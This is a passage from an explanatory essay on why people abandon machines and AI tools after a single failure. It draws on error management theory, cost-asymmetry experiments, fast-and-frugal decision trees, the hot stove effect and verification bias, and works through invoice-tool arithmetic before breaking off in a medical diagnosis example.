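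Johnson and colleagues also point to evidence that people are poor Bayesian reasoners. This is necessary for the argument but not sufficient, because people who reason badly do not necessarily err towards the less harmful mistake. Some of the models that they count in the theory's favour do not deal with beliefs. Foster and Kokko, for example, deliberately kept psychology out of their model of superstition so that it would apply to any organism, including bacteria. Their model therefore cannot show that people hold distorted beliefs.

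The theory's breadth also makes it hard to test. Johnson and colleagues suggest that it fits most or all psychological biases, since the costs of two errors are almost never exactly equal. It could therefore fit a user who abandons a machine after one failure or one who keeps relying on it, depending on whether misplaced trust or misplaced distrust was the costlier error. Unless researchers measure those costs beforehand, neither reaction is evidence for or against the theory.

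Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013), in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, argued for a similar distinction in the same issue of the same journal. Their immediate targets were two related ideas, that overestimating one's chances helps in conflicts and that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better. They argued that cognitive biases can be optimal, while outcome biases are suboptimal. By an outcome bias they presumably mean behaviour that fails to achieve the best result. This differs from a choice bias, which the bookkeeper shows even though she is doing as well as she can. They thought that an evolutionary theory of biased belief might have to explain how the mechanisms behind behaviour came to have their limits. They also warned that evidence would be hard to collect, because a cognitive bias is part of a person's private experience.

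Johnson and colleagues' list partly meets this demand by naming the kinds of limits that could matter, but it does not show that any of them produced a particular bias. They attribute much of the disagreement to biologists asking what a behaviour is for while psychologists ask how the mind produces it. Marshall's three co-authors later helped to develop another answer. In *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments* (2014), Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues point out that animals, including humans, evolved in a complex and varied world, while researchers usually study their decisions in very simple settings. A rule that suits the complex world can look irrational in the simple setting. If so, a strong reaction to a single software error in a laboratory may come from a rule that works well elsewhere, rather than from distorted beliefs.

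### One behaviour, three possible causes

Whichever view is correct, we cannot infer what someone believes from cautious behaviour alone. McKay and Efferson extend their model to people who are unsure whether the costs are unequal. Such a person can become more cautious because she raises her estimate of the failure rate or the cost ratio, or because she becomes more confident that the costs are unequal.

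Let *q* be the probability that the costs are unequal, and suppose that the two errors are otherwise equally costly. Leaving out the random noise that McKay and Efferson include in people's choices, the stopping threshold becomes

1/(2 + *q*(*z* − 1))

which is the familiar 1/(1 + *z*) when *q* is 1, and 50% when *q* is 0.

Suppose a colleague rechecks some of the bookkeeper's entries. If he rechecks an entry, she loses one minute to an error in it, the same as she loses by needlessly typing the invoice. If he doesn't, she loses 60 minutes. She thinks he is as likely to recheck an entry as not and that the tool fails 2% of the time, so she uses it, and it makes a mistake.

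| What the mistake changes | Failure rate | Cost ratio without a recheck | Chance of no recheck | Stopping threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2% | 60 | 50% | 3.2% |
| Her opinion of the tool | 4% | 60 | 50% | 3.2% |
| Her estimate of the repair time | 2% | 120 | 50% | 1.6% |
| Her confidence in the colleague | 2% | 60 | 90% | 1.8% |

Any one of these changes is enough to make her stop, but only a higher estimate of the failure rate means she thinks less of the tool. If the mistake taught her that repairs take 120 minutes, she should drop the tool even if she also lowered her estimate of its failure rate to 1.7%.

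Researchers who record only whether people use a machine can't tell whether a failure changed their opinion of it or their view of the stakes. Trust ratings, which are already a weak guide to what people do, don't separate the two either. Someone who answers "How much do you trust this system?" on a scale from 1 to 7 may already be taking the stakes into account, so a fall from 6 to 4 could mean she expects more errors or thinks each one would do more harm. Researchers would learn more by asking how many of the next 100 outputs she expects to be wrong and how much harm a wrong one would do her, and then watching what she does.

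Making the two errors equally costly also helps, because people's choices then show which outcome they think is more likely. McKay and Efferson discuss an experiment by Wilke and Barrett in which people predicted hits and misses and earned the same amount for correctly predicting either. Participants expected streaks even though the sequence was as random as coin tosses. This looks like a belief bias, but every way of guessing would have earned the same on average, so people with accurate beliefs had no reason to avoid betting on streaks.

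McKay and Efferson's remedy is to design tasks in which the biased guess loses money. If people know that a sequence of 100 contains exactly 50 hits and the first two are both hits, the chance of a third is 48/98, so they should bet on a miss. A similar test for trust in machines would make both errors cost the same and use a machine good enough that people earn less if they stop using it. Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasting experiments come close to meeting these conditions.

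### An experiment that separates costs from evolved bias

In *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020) varied the present costs of errors independently of a cue for a supposed evolved bias. They ran 20 sessions at the University of Zurich with 670 people. In a typical round, one participant rolled a die out of sight to decide whether the hidden colour was red (a one in three chance) or blue. The other 34 then guessed the colour in turn, each after seeing a private hint that was right 60% of the time.

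In some sessions, a correct guess earned 3 Swiss francs and a wrong one lost 3, whichever colour was true. In others, the gain and the loss rose to 6 francs if the true colour was red. Counting the forgone gain, missing red then cost 12 francs and missing blue cost 6.

The description of the payoffs for red also differed for some participants, who read "We will punish you" instead of learning that their income would fall after a wrong guess. Efferson and colleagues wanted this wording to trigger "hyperactive agency detection", a hypothetical tendency to suspect hidden agents behind events. This tendency might have evolved because overlooking an enemy was worse than imagining one.

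Red guesses rose from 16.9% when the errors were equally costly to 58.8% when missing red was costlier. The wording had no detectable effect.

The threshold formula predicts a shift in this direction. A red hint raises the probability of red from 33% to 43%, while a blue hint lowers it to 25%. With equal costs the threshold is 50%, so a person with accurate beliefs who wants to maximize her average earnings should never guess red. With unequal costs the threshold is 33%, so she should follow her hint, which means guessing red about 47% of the time if she can't see anyone else's guess.

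Participants guessed red more often than this under both sets of costs. Random mistakes could explain the 16.9%, but would not push the other figure above half. Some people may have feared the 6-franc loss more than the formula assumes, copied others, or overestimated the chance of red, but their guesses alone don't show which.

The result for the wording is harder to interpret. Efferson and colleagues allow that people may have the bias and that the wording failed to trigger it, or triggered it too weakly to detect. In their model, only a strong bias reliably drives beliefs away from the truth; with a weaker one, people still move toward the truth as they learn but never quite reach it. Because the wording was about unseen agents, its failure is only weak evidence against an evolved wariness that machines might trigger.

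The experiment also suggests how distrust could spread without distorted beliefs. In some sessions, participants could see the guesses of everyone before them. When missing red was costlier, these groups tended to settle on a single colour, which differed from group to group. Similarly, one office might avoid a tool that another relies on, only because its first users had worse luck with it.

### Could wariness of people carry over to machines?

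Since selection cannot have shaped reactions to software, an evolved bias against machines would have to come from a bias that evolved for another reason. One candidate is a readiness to believe warnings. In *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014) asked 202 American volunteers to rate the truth of statements presented as news extracts. Ten facts came in two versions, one stressing a danger and the other a benefit, and each participant saw only one version of each fact. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the truth of the danger versions at 4.74 on average and the benefit versions at 4.34.

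This is a difference in belief, because nobody had to act on the statements. It may still be reasonable. As Fessler and colleagues point out, someone who chooses to mention a danger is implicitly giving a warning, and listeners may take that into account. They also cite research in which people more readily believed that a product was dangerous than that it was safe. This bias could help rumours about a faulty AI system spread. It is less relevant to a user who has just watched the system fail, because she doesn't have to decide whether to believe a report.

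Dealings between people can also favour trust. Yamagishi, Terai and colleagues (2007), in *The Social Exchange Heuristic*, applied error management to the prisoner's dilemma. In their version, two strangers each decide whether to keep a sum of money or give it to the other, and the experimenter doubles whatever is given. Keeping the money always pays more, yet many people give. Yamagishi and colleagues argue that they do so because people in everyday life seldom know whether selfishness will go unnoticed. Someone who wrongly fears detection loses one gift, but someone who wrongly feels safe may lose her reputation and all the exchanges that would have followed. A habit of cooperating, which they call the social exchange heuristic, avoids the more damaging error.

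Yamagishi and colleagues predicted that people would cooperate less if they did not feel they were already dealing with a partner. In their first experiment, 78 Japanese students played for 400 yen. Of those who went straight into a game, 70.6% gave the money away, compared with 37.0% of those who first had to choose between two versions of the game. Having to choose may simply have made people think harder, so the researchers ran another experiment with 105 students. Those who already had an anonymous partner gave an average of 335 yen out of 800, while those who would get a partner only after deciding gave 219.

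Students' expectations varied with their behaviour. Those with a partner expected to receive 305 yen and the others expected 212, both slightly less than people in the same position actually gave. The experiment therefore gives no sign that the heuristic works by making people think too well of others. Yamagishi and colleagues also leave open whether the heuristic comes from natural selection, individual learning or imitation.

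If this habit carried over to machines unchanged, it would make people too trusting at the start. But it depends on a partner who can return a favour or hold a grudge, and a machine normally does neither. People's reaction to a selfish partner is a more promising explanation for sudden distrust. In earlier studies that Yamagishi and colleagues review, between 61% and 75% of people cooperated after their partner had cooperated, while 88% to 100% refused after their partner had refused. Cutting off a selfish person makes sense because she has shown she is willing to exploit others, and being cut off may lead her to behave better next time. A GPS that picks a blocked road has shown no such willingness, and deleting it will not improve its directions.

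Error management may also favour belief when the costlier error is a false accusation. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) showed 647 Americans an email from someone called Alex, which ChatGPT had drafted. People told that AI had written it thought much less of Alex. People told nothing about AI rated Alex as highly as those told that Alex had written every word. Ratings were slightly lower among people told only that AI might have written the email. The size of the drop implies that this group saw a 19% chance of AI authorship, although 46% of the sample had used AI to write or edit messages in the previous two weeks.

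Among other explanations, Zhu and Molnar suggest that people may prefer being fooled to accusing an honest sender, which need not be a belief bias. The 19% figure assumes that people weigh the good and bad impressions by their probabilities, but someone who gives Alex the benefit of the doubt does not. When Zhu and Molnar asked directly, participants guessed that 42% of Americans had used AI to write or edit messages at some point. That is a different question, but the answer is consistent with people suspecting more than their ratings suggest.

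Zhu and Molnar did not test this explanation, and it does not fit all their results. A false accusation would have been just as unfair in the group that heard nothing about AI, yet that group rated Alex more highly than the group with a reason for suspicion. Most people in the group that heard nothing had probably not thought about AI.

Wrongly distrusting a machine does less social harm than falsely accusing a colleague, because software takes no offence. People might therefore stop relying on a machine sooner than on a colleague, even if they thought both equally reliable. Their choices would be biased while their beliefs remained accurate. This bias should be weaker where a manager chose the tool and will resent anyone who rejects it.

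### Competence, morality and betrayal

Trust in a person covers both her competence and her morality, and a single moral failure is usually more informative than a single mistake. Even competent people make mistakes, so one mistake should lower an estimate of someone's competence only slightly. But honest people hardly ever steal, so one theft is almost decisive evidence of dishonesty. A single failure is similarly decisive for someone who thought that a tool never failed. A user who responds to a machine's mistake as she would to a theft will overreact, because the mistake is normally evidence only about competence.

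People may not separate competence from honesty very well. Zhu and Molnar's participants rated Alex on ten traits, including "skilled", "intelligent", "sincere" and "trustworthy", and the ratings were so closely correlated that the researchers averaged them into one score. If users judge machines the same way, a system that performs incompetently could seem dishonest too.

Moral distrust is appropriate toward the people behind a machine. In Paaßen and colleagues' example of a health insurer, customers can learn a lot about the insurer's intentions from a single discovery, but they would learn little about the system's accuracy from a single wrong score.

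Betrayal aversion is being less willing to risk a loss through someone's breach of trust than the same loss through bad luck. A machine without intentions cannot literally betray anyone, but people may still feel betrayed when a device that was supposed to protect them harms them. That feeling is part of the harm of misplaced trust, so it raises *z* and lowers the threshold. People can act on the feeling without believing anything false about the machine.

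How much weight the feeling deserves depends on who bears the consequences. A driver may reasonably accept a slightly higher risk of an accident to avoid one that her own car would cause. A doctor who rejects the more accurate of two diagnostic systems because its errors feel like betrayals makes that trade for her patients, who will bear the extra errors and may not share the feeling.

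## When does a simple rule such as "stop after a failure" work well?

To find her stopping threshold, the bookkeeper had to know what each error cost and assume that the tool's failure rate never changed. Most people know much less about the machines they use, and few would do the arithmetic anyway. "Stop after a failure" requires neither, but it works much better in some settings than in others.

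### Risk, uncertainty and small samples

Neth and Gigerenzer (2015), in *Heuristics*, distinguish risk from uncertainty. Under risk, people know their options, the possible consequences and the probabilities, as in a lottery. Under uncertainty, they lack some of this knowledge and may not even be able to list everything that could happen. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, thought probability theory didn't apply even to planning a picnic, because something unexpected might happen. In her sums, the bookkeeper treated her choice as one of risk. But she faces uncertainty if the supplier can alter the tool overnight, or if a wrong entry might set off a tax audit she has never thought of.

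When people have to estimate probabilities from a few observations, they can sometimes predict better by ignoring part of what they know. Neth and Gigerenzer explain this with a standard formula:

prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias here means statistical bias, the error that would remain if someone averaged her estimates over many samples. It is separate from belief bias and choice bias. Variance is the error from depending on the one sample she has. A method that considers more details usually has less bias but more variance, because it must estimate more quantities from the same data.

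Suppose the invoice tool misreads 2% of printed invoices and 6% of handwritten ones, and the bookkeeper doesn't know these rates. She can count the errors on each kind separately, or ignore the difference and use one overall rate. The overall rate is biased, about two percentage points too high for printed invoices and two too low for handwritten ones, but it draws on twice as many invoices as either separate rate.

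| Invoices seen of each kind | Typical error with separate rates | Typical error with one rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.4 points | 3.7 points |
| 200 | 1.4 points | 2.2 points |

Until she has seen about 48 invoices of each kind, she estimates the tool's reliability better by ignoring a difference that really exists.

Investors face the same problem on a larger scale. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for a model that calculates how much to put into each asset from estimates of every asset's average return and of how the returns vary together. A much older rule, found in the Talmud, is to divide the money equally. In a comparison that Neth and Gigerenzer cite, Markowitz's model and its modern variants did not outperform equal division. Markowitz used the simple rule for his own money. His model would outperform equal division with plenty of relevant data and a stable market.

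### Trees that lean towards one error

"Stop after a failure" is a type of rule called a fast-and-frugal tree, which consists of a few yes-or-no questions in a fixed order. At each question except the last, one answer leads to a decision and the other leads to the next question. Both answers to the last question lead to a decision.

*A Signal-Detection Analysis of Fast-and-Frugal Trees* (Luan, Schooler and Gigerenzer, 2011) describes a fast-and-frugal tree for emergency doctors who see patients with severe chest pain. If the heart trace shows a particular change, the patient goes to coronary care. If it does not, and chest pain is not the main complaint, the patient goes to a regular bed. If chest pain is the main complaint, the doctor looks for five other danger signs and sends the patient to coronary care if any of them is present.

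Luan and colleagues proved that a tree's exits determine which error it makes more often. Two trees can have the same questions in the same order but different exits. The one that can raise an alarm at the first question where the exits differ will catch at least as many real dangers as the other, and give at least as many false alarms, whatever exits come later. A doctor can therefore make a tree more cautious by changing a single exit, without calculating a threshold.

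"Stop after a failure" is the most cautious decision tree possible when the danger is a bad tool. After each use, the user asks whether the tool failed, and she keeps it only if the answer is always no. She will rarely keep a bad tool, so the rule protects her against misplaced trust, but it also leads to more misplaced distrust. The opposite tree would have her keep the tool at its first success and drop it only if it failed every time. With ten invoices per trial, she would drop a tool with a 20% failure rate about once in ten million trials.

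Luan and colleagues simulated decision trees with three questions, giving 10 points for a correct decision and subtracting 10 for a false alarm and 50 for a missed danger. The most cautious tree scored highest. When they swapped the two penalties, it scored far below all the others.

Even when a miss is the worse error, the most cautious tree isn't always the best. The data behind the chest-pain tree covered only 89 patients. On those data, a version in which every early exit led to coronary care separated the patients poorly, scoring 0.73 on a measure where guessing scores 0, while the original tree scored 1.90. Luan and colleagues therefore preferred the original, although most people would rather admit a healthy patient than miss a heart attack.

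They also compared the trees with an ideal model that weighs all the evidence, after training both on cases with known answers. The ideal model did worse until it had about 200 cases. The most cautious tree did as well with 20 cases as with 2,000, because the order of its questions makes no difference and so didn't have to be learned. For the bookkeeper, a "case" would be a whole tool whose quality she had already established, and she is unlikely to have tried 20, let alone 200.

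### Ten uses or two hundred

Suppose that good tools fail on 1% of invoices and bad ones on 20%. By the bookkeeper's figures, a good tool saves her an average of 40 seconds per invoice and a bad one loses her 5.6 minutes. She tries each tool on 10 invoices and drops it if it fails at all. A bad tool gets through all 10 without a failure 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰) and a good one 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰), so she rejects 89% of bad tools and 10% of good ones.

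| Length of the trial | Bad tools rejected | Good tools rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 5 uses | 67% | 5% |
| 10 uses | 89% | 10% |
| 20 uses | 99% | 18% |
| 50 uses | Almost 100% | 39% |
| 200 uses | Almost 100% | 87% |

After 20 uses, hardly any bad tools are left to catch, so a longer trial mostly removes good ones. The rule needs a time window because someone who never stops applying it will eventually reject every tool that isn't perfect.

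The right window depends on how common bad tools are. If one in ten is bad, an untried tool has an expected failure rate of 2.9%, just under the bookkeeper's threshold of 3.0%, and is worth trying. When its first failure comes after *n* successes, the odds that it is bad are

(1/9) × 20 × (0.80/0.99)<sup>*n*</sup>

Before she tried the tool, the odds that it was bad were 1/9. A failure multiplies those odds by 20, because a bad tool is 20 times as likely to fail as a good one, and each success lowers them by about a fifth. She should drop the tool if *n* is 13 or less, because the expected failure rate is then above 3.0%, and keep it if *n* is 14 or more. She should therefore stop after a failure only if it happens within the first 14 uses.

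Within that window, "stop after a failure" leads to exactly the same decisions as the full calculation, whereas the single failure rate beat the calculation for small samples by ignoring information. The rule's advantage is that she needs only a rough idea of how common bad tools are. If half of all tools were bad, the window would extend to 25 uses, so she would still be right to drop one that failed within 14. Overestimating how common bad tools are matters more, because if only one in a hundred were bad, the window would shrink to the first three uses.

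Even with a sensible window, such as the first 10 uses, about half the tools she drops after one failure are good if one tool in ten is bad. If she waited for a second failure, she would reject just 0.4% of the good tools but would catch only 62% of the bad ones. Stopping after one failure is better for her because using a bad tool loses her more than eight times as much per invoice as doing without a good one. Her colleague who repairs a wrong entry in five minutes breaks even with a bad tool, so he has no reason to use either rule.

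### A tool that may have changed

These windows assume that a good tool stays good. *Psychological AI* (Gigerenzer, 2023) shows why this matters with two cases. In the first, a buyer knows that among several hundred cars, one Volvo and a dozen Saabs have broken down, and then hears that a neighbour's new Volvo broke down yesterday. One more breakdown barely changes the record, so the Volvo is probably still the better buy. In the second, a parent is choosing whether a child should swim in the river or climb trees. Among many hundreds of children, one had an accident in the river and a dozen fell out of trees, but yesterday a crocodile ate a neighbour's child in the river. The numbers are almost the same as for the cars, but the parent should keep the child out of the water because the crocodile is probably still there.

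Suppose that with each invoice there is a 1 in 500 chance that an unannounced update has permanently turned a bookkeeper's good tool into a bad one. After a long run of successes, the expected failure rate settles at about 1.2%, and a single misread invoice raises it to 4.3%. The bookkeeper should then stop using the tool, even after thousands of correct entries. One failure after a long run is enough reason to stop if the chance of a hidden change is at least about 1 in 880 per invoice, but not if it is lower.

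She shouldn't stop for long, though. If she can still see how the tool would have read the invoices she types herself, three correct readings in a row bring the expected failure rate back under 3.0%. A pause suits a tool that may have changed, but it requires some way of watching the tool while not relying on it.

Gigerenzer's main evidence for relying on recent events comes from predicting flu. Google Flu Trends used people's searches to estimate the share of doctor visits that were for flu. Its engineers had trained it on years when flu peaked in winter, and it predicted too few visits for months after swine flu appeared in the spring of 2009. After they made it more complex, it predicted too many in 100 of 108 weeks. Gigerenzer and his co-workers tested a simple rule, which was to predict that this week's share would equal last week's. Between 2007 and 2015, the rule was off by 9% on average,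 compared with 20% for Google's system. But in another study, complex models failed to beat the rule only when predicting one or two weeks ahead. At three or four weeks, a neural network did best.

The flu rule follows the latest figure whether it is good or bad, so it corrects itself a week after a false alarm. "Stop after a failure" has no such correction, because the user reacts only to failures.

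### Features that help or defeat the rule

Whatever makes misplaced trust the costlier error strengthens the case for stopping early. Other features of the setting matter as well:

| | The rule works well | The rule works badly |
|---|---|---|
| **Record so far** | A few uses | Hundreds of uses |
| **Earlier evidence** | Quality unknown | Published test results |
| **Stability** | The tool may change without notice | The tool stays the same |
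| **Alternatives** | An equally promising tool is available | Only a worse fallback |
| **Other users** | No contact with them | A shared log of results |

Published test results, like the bookkeeper's record of 1,000 invoices, can make one new failure almost irrelevant. They are less useful if the testers used a different kind of invoice from the bookkeeper's. Gigerenzer notes a similar problem in medicine, where hospitals often use algorithms that others developed on different patients.

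If the bookkeeper can switch to an untried tool at no cost, she only has to ask which of the two is less likely to be bad. Neither the cost ratio nor the share of bad tools on the market affects the answer. She should switch if her current tool's first failure comes within 15 uses, and stay if it comes later. The same cutoff applies to her colleague with the five-minute repairs. A shopper who abandons one app for another after an early mistake may therefore be acting sensibly even if neither error is worse than the other, and her behaviour would not be evidence for error management.

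The rule works less well when people share their results. Suppose 50 bookkeepers each use the same tool 10 times. When each follows the rule alone, about 5 will drop the tool if it is good and about 45 if it is bad. If they pool their results, a good tool will have failed about 5 times in 500 uses and a bad one about 100 times, so the two are easy to tell apart. But if everyone stops as soon as anyone reports a failure, they are applying the rule to all 500 uses, and they will abandon a good tool 99% of the time.

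### Caution in groups

Tump, Wolf and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding costly mistakes in groups*, simulated how caution evolves when people can see what others do. Each simulated individual gathered private evidence about whether there was a danger, then either decided at once or waited to see what others chose. Individuals differed in how strongly they leaned towards raising the alarm, how much evidence they wanted and how readily they copied others. Those with higher payoffs were more likely to pass on their traits. The simulations ran for 1,000 generations with groups of 1 to 50, and the penalty for missing a danger was up to four times that for a false alarm.

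When misses carried a larger penalty than false alarms, lone individuals and small groups whose members shared their earnings evolved a bias towards assuming danger. Large groups that shared earnings evolved no such bias, even when the penalty for a miss was at its highest relative to that for a false alarm. Their best-informed members tended to decide first and the rest copied them, so these groups missed few dangers even without a bias. A slight bias in each member would have spread through the group and caused many false alarms.

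Individuals who earned only for themselves evolved a stronger bias at every group size. The bias protected them from serious misses but gave everyone else misleading information, and large groups of these individuals did substantially worse than large groups that shared their earnings. In an office, a worker who hastily stops using a tool can likewise benefit herself but harm colleagues who follow her example.

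The groups did well by copying because the quickest to decide were usually the best informed. When Tump and colleagues weakened that link, less copying was sometimes better. The link is doubtful for software, where the first person to give up on a good tool may only have been the first to encounter one of its rare errors. The simulations also stop at a cost ratio of 4, well below the bookkeeper's 32. Still, they weaken the argument that everyone should be biased against an error because it is the worse one. An office that shares its results would do better if staff reported failures and successes accurately and the firm accounted for the unequal costs once, when deciding whether to keep the tool.

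### People and algorithms in different worlds

Some researchers use the distinction between risk and uncertainty to explain algorithm aversion. Burton, Stein and Jensen (2019) reviewed 61 articles published between 1950 and 2018 in *A Systematic Review of Algorithm Aversion in Augmented Decision Making*, and called this kind of explanation "divergent rationalities". Jason Burton had already set out the idea in The Decision Lab's *Algorithms for Simpler Decision-Making (2/2)* (2018). Designers build algorithms to optimise as if the probabilities and consequences were known, but people usually have to decide without knowing them, so they rely on heuristics. A user who has already formed an intuitive judgement receives a number from a process she can't follow, and can only accept or reject it. In Burton's view, users follow their intuition "time and again". He suggests building algorithms as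 fast-and-frugal trees, so that people can follow each step and contribute to it.

This might explain why people dislike an algorithm's advice in general. It explains less well why they turn against it after a failure, since the mismatch between the two ways of reasoning existed before the failure. Dietvorst has since proposed a different explanation with Soaham Bharti. They found that people in uncertain settings accept a higher risk of very bad human forecasts for a better chance of very good ones, according to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* This is close to the opposite of error management, because such people reject the algorithm to gamble on an excellent result.

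Gigerenzer's stable-world principle holds that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with large amounts of data, while human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Staying Smart in a Smart World*, he said more strongly that algorithms "are not good" where human behaviour is involved or someone has to predict the future. If he is right, people would have a general reason to distrust AI outside games and routine industrial work.

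His own evidence gives that conclusion little support. The flu study compared a complex algorithm with a simple one and included no human forecasters. He also describes a rule that predicts which defendants will fail to appear in court, using only their age and how often they have failed to appear before. It matched models that used 64 facts about each defendant, and it outperformed professional judges. When a complex algorithm performs poorly in an unstable world, the best fallback may be a simpler algorithm.

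The larger objection is that AI has since succeeded at many tasks that are not well defined. The blogger Performative Bafflement, in *human relevances last gasp*, points out that Gigerenzer's book appeared in 2022, before GPT-4, and accuses him of an unjustified disdain for algorithms. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell lists some of AI's successes in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review. Several fit the principle, since mathematics has fixed rules and weather forecasters have stable physics and decades of data. Conversation fits less well, because nobody can list in advance what a user will ask and many questions have no single right answer, yet language models handle them well.

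Gigerenzer has applied the principle to language models. According to El Podcast's *Why AI Still Loses to Humans*, he thinks they correlate words without understanding them, and that AI "works well where tomorrow is like yesterday". He counts translation among the stable tasks. In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg (2024) argue similarly that AI predicts from data while people reason from theories about causes, so AI will not replace human decision-making under uncertainty. These replies are about how AI works, but the objection is about what it can do. If a task counts as stable only after AI has mastered it, the principle can't be wrong, but nobody can use it to decide which systems to distrust. Its supporters would have to classify tasks beforehand and then compare AI with people on each kind.

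Medicine would be a good place to try such a rule. *Artificial intelligence should genuinely support clinical reasoning and decision making* argues that developers of medical AI often assume a predictable setting and a problem with one best solution, whereas doctors work with incomplete information and often weigh several acceptable treatments. This is a reason to test these systems on realistic cases, but it doesn't show that doctors would do better than the systems on those cases.

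The case for stopping after a failure depends on how well the user knows the particular system and on whether that system may have changed. This is true whichever side of this argument is right, and however open-ended the system's work is.

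## What does distrust cost once it stops people from learning?

If the bookkeeper stops relying on her tool too soon, she can easily correct the mistake as long as she still sees how it would have read the invoices she types herself. If she cancels her subscription, she learns nothing more about the tool. People usually find out when they were wrong to rely on a system, because something goes wrong, but not when they were wrong to decline it. The feedback is one-sided, since people learn whether the system was right only when they rely on it.

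The stopping threshold leaves out the value of learning about the tool because it treats each invoice as a separate decision. Suppose an untried tool is equally likely to be good, failing on 1% of invoices, or bad, failing on 20%. It then has a 10.5% chance of failing on the next invoice, which is above the bookkeeper's threshold of 3.0%. Using it for that invoice would lose her 2.5 minutes on average, so by the threshold she should never try it. But if she has 200 invoices and uses the tool until it first fails, she gains about 15 minutes on average, provided she notices the failure at once. A bad tool lasts about five invoices on average, while a good one lasts about 87 and saves her 40 seconds on each. If she declines to try the tool, she spends a minute typing each invoice and also loses the chance to find out whether it is good.

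### Cynicism about strangers

The clearest evidence that one-sided feedback sustains distrust comes from an experiment on trust between people. In *Why So Cynical?* (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2010), participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one with money. According to *The Trust Gap*, by the psychologist Jeremy Dean, there were 120 participants and 56 videos. Participants could keep €7.50 or give it to the person in the video, in which case it grew to €30. That person could then split the €30 equally or keep it all.

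Participants lost €7.50 if they trusted a selfish stranger and missed a gain of €7.50 if they refused a generous one. Because the two errors cost the same, trusting paid off on average if more than half of the strangers would share. Participants thought that only 52% would share, but 80% would have. They were just as pessimistic when they could earn money for accurate estimates, which suggests that their beliefs were biased and not just that they chose cautiously.

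Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues describe three kinds of feedback in *Trust as a personal resource*. Some participants learned what every stranger had decided, some learned only the decisions of strangers they had trusted, and some learned nothing. Those who saw every outcome raised their estimate to 71% and handed over the money 70.1% of the time. The other participants did not realise that they had been too pessimistic. Fetchenhauer and colleagues now write that full feedback made the bias vanish, but the original abstract reports only a reduction, which fits an estimate of 71% better.

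Participants were already cynical when they arrived at the laboratory, and one-sided feedback failed to remove their distrust, even though they saw what happened each time they trusted someone. Perhaps they attributed the good results to their own skill at picking honest faces. A bookkeeper who gives her tool only the neatest invoices could similarly attribute its successes to her choice of invoices.

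Some researchers see this cynicism as an example of error management. Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* quotes Fetchenhauer and colleagues summarising the idea as "better safe than sorry". But playing safe brought no advantage in this game. One-sided feedback may explain why people stay cynical anyway, but the experiment can't show whether the cynicism evolved.

People can also learn from feedback about machines. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), over four trials with feedback, a helpful assistant became more persuasive and an unhelpful one became less persuasive.

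### The hot stove effect

A cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on any stove again, hot or cold. *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect and the tendency to rely on small samples* traces this observation to Mark Twain. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, used it to explain why people and organisations can seem afraid of risk and change. If they repeat whatever has gone well and avoid whatever has gone badly, they will tend to reject options that look worse at first than they really are, especially risky or unfamiliar ones.

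Suppose 1,000 bookkeepers try the same good tool, which fails on 1% of invoices. Each drops it if it fails within the first 14 uses, which is the right policy if one tool in ten is bad. About 131 of them will happen to see a failure that early and stop using it. Each of these 131 has seen the tool fail on at least 7% of invoices, and that figure will never change because they have stopped collecting evidence. The other 869 carry on, and their observed failure rates move closer to the true rate of 1%.

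With a bad tool, about 4% of bookkeepers would see no failures in 14 uses and overrate it. But they would keep using it and soon see enough failures to correct their opinion. Experience therefore corrects people who overrate a tool more reliably than people who underrate it.

Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that the effect remains when people merely use something less after a bad start. In one example, the payoffs average zero in the long run. A learner observes two payoffs, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. If the first two average +1, the expected overall average is only 1/6, because ten new payoffs dilute them. If the first two average −1, the expected overall average is −2/3, because only one new payoff dilutes them.

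Good and bad starts are equally likely, but bad ones have a more lasting influence. When the payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, the mean of learners' overall averages is −0.14, and 59% of learners end up with a negative average. With a standard deviation of 5, the bias grows to −0.71. The bias fades if people keep collecting evidence for long enough, but someone who has dropped a tool no longer collects any.

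These learners weigh every observation equally, so their bias comes from which observations they have. Learners who use Bayes' rule correctly are accurate on average, but Denrell shows that most of them underestimate the payoff when payoffs follow a bell curve and learners sample more after good early results. The few who overestimate it make larger errors, which balances the average. A survey in which most former users underrate a tool is therefore weak evidence that they reasoned badly.

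*Hot Stove Effect*, a summary of this research, also describes some field evidence, a study by Dittmar and Duchin of executives whose earlier employers had gone bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks. These executives held less debt and invested less, which fits the theory, but they may have learned something true about debt.

People who have not yet seen a tool fail can instead trust it too much. *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* explains that they tend to rely on small samples, which seldom contain rare events, and so they give rare events too little weight. After the first failure, the same user might trust the tool too little for years.

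Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning makes people more willing to try risky and new options, but also more likely to persist with bad ones. The bookkeeper faced the same trade-off when she considered waiting for a second failure before dropping a tool.

### A doctor who may never know

Sometimes people keep using a machine and still can't tell whether it is better than they are. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023), a decision maker such as a doctor must decide in each case whether to act, for instance by ordering a biopsy. She has her own opinion and a machine's recommendation, but she doesn't know whether the machine is better than she is. She revises her view of it only when she acts, because only the biopsy reveals whether she or the machine was right. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this "verification bias".

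Suppose that 10% of patients have a disease, and that a doctor correctly identifies 80% of ill patients and 80% of healthy ones. Her diagnostic machine could be a better kind, which correctly identifies 90% of each group, or a worse kind, which identifies 70%. She orders a biopsy if a patient's chance of disease seems to be above the 10% average. When she and the machine disagree, she should follow the machine if she thinks it is more likely than not the better kind.

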